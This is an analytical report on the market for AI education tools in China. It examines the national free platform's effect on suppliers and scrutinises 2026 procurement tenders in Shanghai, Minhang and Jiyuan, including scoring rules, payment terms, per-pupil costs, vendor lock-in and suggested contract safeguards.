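Publishers are in the best position to supply systems for school textbooks, because a technology company that can replace its language model in a few weeks still has no substitute for the approved history textbook. Publishers' rights to the text also help them in disputes about mistakes, since they can refuse to let it appear in an assistant they have not tested. But a publisher with no real competitor has little reason to work quickly or make a good assistant.

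Course platforms have a different advantage, which is data about how students learn. If 16,000 people in a course each answer ten questions, the platform collects 160,000 answers, which is plenty to find a question that confuses good students or a video after which many people give up. A specialised course with 60 students produces only 600 answers, so the advantage is mostly in popular subjects.

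It is also hard to tell from the data why a student stopped watching. The student may have been confused or may have left to eat dinner. Platforms need to combine their logs with good tests and conversations with students, and a new competitor can test and talk to students without years of old data.

Hardware companies have an advantage because their equipment is already in classrooms. A teacher who uses a Seewo screen every morning can try a new tool without another login or training session. This convenience can keep a mediocre tool in use for years. It matters less for homework, where pupils may have only a printed sheet or their parents' phone.

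General model makers have the least influence over schools that buy through another supplier, because the school may never know which model it is using. They have much more influence over pupils at home, where a paid tutor has to be better than the free chatbot a child already has. Many children will judge the two by how quickly each gives them the answer.

Several companies will probably share most contracts. For a digital mathematics textbook, a provincial publisher might provide the approved text, iFlytek the exercises and marking, and Alibaba the underlying model. XuetangX or iCourse could manage a smart MOOC through a similar partnership. These partnerships are sensible, but if the AI tutor gives a child a wrong explanation, each company can blame the others. The publisher should be responsible for a textbook assistant and the university for a MOOC, because they put their names on the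 content.

### Does a free national platform shrink the market?

ZEGO's *White Paper on AI and Real Time Interactive Applications in the Education Industry* quotes an iResearch forecast that sales of AI education products and services in China will grow from 344.2 billion yuan in 2025 to 891 billion in 2028. ZEGO sells audio and video technology to companies in this market, so it benefits from enthusiasm about it. iFlytek's entire education revenue is only about 2.6% of the 2025 figure, so the forecast must cover far more than the systems in Article 12, probably including a great deal that families buy.

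The national platform could shrink this market because a small company that sells a lesson-plan generator now has to persuade a school to pay for something the state provides free. The company may also have to persuade an official who has read Article 10's warning about duplicated work.

Article 11's plan to put the best agents on the national platform could make it even harder for companies to sell them to counties. A selected company would reach millions of possible users, but the plan does not specify what the company would earn. If every school can use the agent for free, counties would have little reason to buy it, and companies may keep their best products off the platform.

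Free tools may instead lead people to want better ones. A teacher who gets used to AI-generated exercises may next want a machine that marks them on paper, which a website cannot do. Schools also need devices, training, repairs and connections to their existing records. The national platform already connects with 59 systems through local channels, so others can build products on it.

Sales so far give this second case some support. iFlytek's education revenue rose by 24% in 2025, the year the ministry launched the intelligent version of the platform. In a May 2026 tender, Shanghai's teacher education institute offered up to 17 million yuan for digital teaching support, although its teachers can use the national tools for free. Neither example shows that the platform caused the spending. Families bought many of iFlytek's tablets, and Shanghai can afford things that poorer places cannot.

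Both effects can happen at once. If free tools take away 40% of paying schools, the remaining 60% would each have to spend two-thirds more for the market to stay the same size. Such an increase is unlikely for lesson plans, where the free version may be good enough. It is much more likely for marking, where a school that starts with mathematics may later add English and physics.

The platform will therefore probably destroy much of the market for simple, general tools and expand the market for equipment, marking and local support. This would be good for public spending but less good for equality, because rich districts could buy the paid extras while poor ones make do with the basic version. The companies would also have every reason to keep the difference noticeable.

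The ministry could find out which effect is larger. It can see how much each county uses the platform's AI tools, and county governments know what they spend on similar products. The ministry could compare counties of similar wealth, before and after the free tools arrived, to see whether counties that used the tools heavily had started to buy less or more.

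## Buying the systems with public money

The Chinese Ministry of Education and its partners give no national funding figure for the plan, so much of what reaches classrooms depends on local purchases. Article 14 encourages "purchasing services" and a funding system led by government, in which universities, companies and the rest of society also take part. Other articles add costs but don't specify who should pay. Article 16, for example, promotes replacing pirated software with legal copies, which may be expensive for a poor county.

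Buying a service means paying a supplier to run a system for a fixed period. The supplier has to keep the software up to date, but when the contract ends, the buyer may own little and needs new funding to keep using the system.

Mixed funding is harder to find in practice. When Shanghai's teacher education institute bought support for online teaching research in 2026, its call for offers listed 1,196,000 yuan from the treasury and nothing from the institute's own funds.

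### What Shanghai asked for

On 28 May 2026, the same institute published a tender for digital teaching support, with a ceiling of 17 million yuan. It gave companies three weeks to bid.

The institute wants "three assistants", for preparing lessons, teaching and homework. About 500,000 teachers and pupils had access to the existing service, and the new contract should raise that number to 800,000 in more than 1,600 schools. The institute justifies the purchase mainly with government policies and user numbers. A more useful statement of need would name a problem, such as the hours grade-seven teachers spend on marking, so that somebody could later check whether those hours had fallen.

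The 17 million yuan pays for a service that ends on 15 March 2027, less than nine months after the bids were due. Only small and medium-sized companies could bid, which ruled out iFlytek. The winner may not subcontract, but it has to combine at least five finished subject applications and one content platform, so its main job is to integrate other companies' products.

The specification requires the service to cover 50 combinations of subject and school stage, plus special, psychological and science education. The supplier also converts publishers' textbooks into web editions with linked videos and exercises. The classroom service must handle at least 50,000 pupils online at once. At 40 pupils per class, that is 1,250 classes, fewer than one per school, so the institute doesn't seem to expect most classes to use it at the same time.

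Some of the other requirements are hard to take literally. Each teacher gets 500 GB of storage and each pupil 50 GB. If 80,000 of the 800,000 users are teachers, the total is 76 million GB, and spending the whole budget on storage would provide only 0.22 yuan per gigabyte. A bidder can only promise this if it expects most people to store very little. The institute also requires twelve months of data integration, although the contract lasts less than nine months.

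The institute doesn't specify a language model. It asks for dozens of agents, for tasks ranging from practising pinyin in primary school to analysing historical sources in senior high school, but sets no accuracy threshold for their answers.

It is more specific about data, requiring applications to support xAPI, a common format for recording what learners do, and to send their data to the city's system. Applications must also share one login and connect to the Shanghai Smart Education Platform, for which the institute issued a separate support tender in June. City, district and school managers each get their own view of the data, and school managers can see a ranking of teachers.

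### How the institute scores the bids

| What bidders are scored on | Points |
|---|---|
| Price | 10 |
| Certificates and similar past contracts | 10 |
| Understanding of the project | 6 |
| Plan for integrating the systems | 18 |
| Plan for the three assistants and content | 5 |
| Plan for data services | 5 |
| Plan for security testing | 2 |
| Staff | 15 |
| Management, safeguards and emergency plans | 21 |
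| Service promises | 8 |

Experts award 72 of the 100 points for written plans, and bidders don't have to demonstrate their software. A company could therefore win without any evaluator seeing the homework assistant mark an answer. The staff criterion also contains a mistake, because it is worth 15 points but a bid that meets every condition gets 12.

The lowest bidder gets all 10 points for price, and the others get proportionally fewer. If one company bids 17 million yuan and another bids 13.6 million, the lower bidder gets 2 more points for saving the public 3.4 million yuan, the same number it would get for a quality-management certificate. Giving price little weight makes sense when cheap software could waste teachers' time, but evaluators should then at least try the software.

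The institute guards against unrealistically low bids. Evaluators must ask bidders to explain any bid below 7.65 million yuan, which is 45% of the ceiling, or below half the average valid bid. The supplier must provide at least 46 staff. If each costs 15,000 yuan a month, eight months of work comes to about 5.5 million yuan, so a bid much below 7.65 million would leave little for software and servers.

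It isn't clear who won or at what price, but the price may have been close to the ceiling. The institute signed its other contract, for online teaching research, at 1,195,020 yuan, which was 980 yuan below that purchase's ceiling.

### Payment, acceptance and renewal

The supplier receives half the price soon after the contract takes effect and the other half in November, after a mid-term check. By then it must also provide a bank guarantee worth 10% of the price. During the last four months of the contract, the institute has paid in full and holds a guarantee of at most 1.7 million yuan. If the service fails the final acceptance test, the institute can still demand a refund, but that is harder than withholding payment.

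To pass that test, the service has to cover more than 800,000 users, fail less than 1% of the time and satisfy at least 90% of users in the trial districts and schools. The quality targets also include a 100% pass rate at acceptance, which is circular. None of the targets measures correct answers, regular use or learning, so a supplier could meet the user target just by creating accounts.

Some of the contract terms are good. The institute may end the contract after more than three interruptions, and the supplier may not use the service to recommend extra paid products. The supplier must also promise to keep the service running until the institute signs its next contract. This protects schools from a gap in service between suppliers, although it's unclear from the document who pays for the extra weeks.

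The institute paid a company 2,648,700 yuan for a pupil-evaluation system under a 2025 contract, then paid the same company 3,825,000 yuan, 44% more, under its 2026 successor. The new contract's title adds pupils' growth records, so some of the increase may pay for extra work.

### A district and a college buy on a smaller scale

In July 2026, the education institute of Shanghai's Minhang district issued a tender for AI course resources and activities, three months after inviting bids for a teaching-agent system. The price is capped at 1 million yuan. The supplier is to improve 30 lessons each for primary and lower-secondary schools, print workbooks, train about 400 teachers and run a learning platform for 44,000 pupils until July 2027.

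Minhang pays half at the start and half only after the finished project passes acceptance, which gives it more control than the city institute has. Its specification is also more precise about AI. The system must offer at least five Chinese models and let the district add or replace models without rebuilding the platform. Teachers must be able to correct the AI's marks and comments.

The district also sets a quota of model calls for each pupil, 294 in grade four and 392 in grade seven. If every pupil used the full quota, the supplier would have to pay for about 15.1 million calls. The prices below are assumptions.

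| Type of call | Number | Price per call | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video | 176,000 | 1 yuan | 176,000 yuan |
| Music | 176,000 | 0.5 yuan | 88,000 yuan |
| Pictures | 1,056,000 | 0.1 yuan | 105,600 yuan |
| Text, code, speech and everything else | 13,684,000 | 0.005 yuan | 68,420 yuan |
| **Total** | **15,092,000** | | **438,020 yuan** |

Model use could take 44% of the budget, or about 10 yuan per pupil. Videos make up just over 1% of the calls but 40% of the cost. A district that needs to save money should cut the eight videos per grade-seven pupil before it limits how many questions pupils can ask a text tutor.

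In August 2026, Jiyuan Vocational and Technical College in Henan, a province much poorer than Shanghai, signed a contract with a Chaoxing company for three years of a "smart teaching" system. The contract requires the supplier to respond to faults within an hour and fix them within 24 hours, whereas the Shanghai institute awards bidders points for the response times they propose. The college gets free upgrades for three years, then has to negotiate a new price at the market rate. If it leaves, the supplier keeps the college's original data for six months.

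A small college has little bargaining power when its contract comes up for renewal, because its teachers will have built three years of courses on the system. It could ask for a maximum renewal price before signing the original contract.

### What one pupil costs

Shanghai's 17 million yuan comes to 10,625 yuan per school, or about 24 yuan per pupil if 720,000 of the users are pupils. Minhang's ceiling is similar, at 23 yuan per pupil, but is for very different purchases. The signed pupil-evaluation contract costs about 5 yuan per pupil if it covers 750,000 secondary pupils.

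These prices leave out most of the cost of using AI in class. The next table treats the 17 million yuan as one year's spending and adds three other costs. It assumes that:

- four pupils share a tablet that costs 1,500 yuan and lasts four years;
- each teacher spends 30 hours a year on training and on checking the system's output, at 80 yuan an hour;
- there are nine pupils per teacher;
- pupils use as many model calls outside the contract as Minhang provides.

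| Cost | Yuan per pupil a year |
|---|---|
| Contract | 24 |
| Shared tablets | 94 |
| Teachers' time | 267 |
| Extra model use | 10 |
| **Total** | **395** |

The contract accounts for 6% of the total cost. If every pupil had a tablet, the total would rise to about 676 yuan. Teachers' time is the largest item but also the least certain, since a system that saved each teacher 45 minutes a week over 40 weeks would offset that cost entirely. A county should therefore care more about whether the system saves teachers time or adds to their work than about negotiating 2 yuan off the contract.

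If only a fifth of pupils use the service every week, the contract alone costs 118 yuan per regular user.

### Purchases that go wrong

Some of these purchases may duplicate each other. The city's 17 million yuan service includes lesson plans, exercises and agents for AI as a school subject. Minhang district is also buying lessons and a platform for that subject, so its teachers could end up choosing between the national, city and district platforms to prepare an AI lesson. The city institute may also be buying overlapping services. Its large tender includes an assistant for teaching research, and its separate contract for 1,195,020 yuan also supports teaching research. In 2025 it signed another contract, worth 1.32 million yuan, to support an "intelligent" system for pupils' research projects.

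If a teacher has three logins for similar tasks, the systems may overlap, though they may also do different things. Before setting a budget, the buyer should list every function and mark those that teachers already have. The contract should let the buyer drop a function and deduct its listed price if the national or city platform starts to offer it for free. Shanghai already asks bidders for an itemised price list, which would make such a clause practical.

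When a buyer cannot move its data to another supplier, the usual sign is that it justifies renewing the contract by the difficulty of leaving. In a March 2026 notice, the Shanghai institute proposed to buy broadband from China Telecom without competition, for up to 1,567,200 yuan. It said that changing supplier would mean moving equipment and could disrupt its services, and that no other company could provide the same internet addresses. Those may be good reasons for a network, but a school could use much the same argument to keep a poor AI tutor because the tutor's maker holds all the school's courses and pupil records.

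The Shanghai contract gives the institute ownership of what the supplier produces, but ownership is of little use unless another system can read the files. The supplier should have to export everything once a term, including question banks, knowledge graphs and teachers' edited lessons, and show that a different system can open a sample. It should also delete its own copies after the final transfer.

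Buyers need to start early. Even if Shanghai's users filled only 5% of their promised storage, copying it over a 10-gigabit-per-second line would take about five weeks. Jiyuan's six months would be enough for that, as long as the supplier cooperates.

The most obvious sign that a specification favours one seller is a brand name. Minhang asks for a connection to at least one mainstream platform for building AI applications, "such as Coze", which belongs to ByteDance. This is fairly harmless, because other platforms also qualify.

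Shanghai's rule on application makers is more restrictive. The supplier has to provide a letter from each maker naming the supplier as its only partner for the project. If the makers of the five applications already in use all back the current integrator, a rival has to find five others that can cover 50 combinations of subject and stage. A non-exclusive letter would show equally well that the supplier has access to the software.

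A buyer should publish a draft specification and ask several companies which requirements they cannot meet. The contract should let the buyer replace any application or model with an equivalent one, for a connection fee agreed in advance. Minhang's rule on replacing models partly provides for this.

Many pupils with an account may never log in, as South Korea's AI textbooks showed. Paying for active users would be better than paying for accounts, but schools might then make pupils log in just to reach a target. If payment depended on exam results, it would depend partly on teaching that suppliers can't control, and suppliers would have a reason to prefer schools with strong pupils.

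A better contract would hold back perhaps 20% of the price until an outside team has tested a sample of the system's answers against an agreed error limit and the supplier has given independent researchers the usage records they need. The buyer could then decide whether to renew based on students' results in a supervised exam taken without AI.

Public buyers can also pay for development without committing to buy the product. In Britain, the education ministry set aside up to £1 million for as many as ten suppliers to develop AI tools that help teachers assess pupils' progress. The notice, Find Tender's *Project_9906 AI Tools for Education Phase 2*, expressly excludes buying the finished tools. A Chinese province could do the same, then open the purchase to every company whose tool passes a classroom trial, including those that developed theirs without public money.
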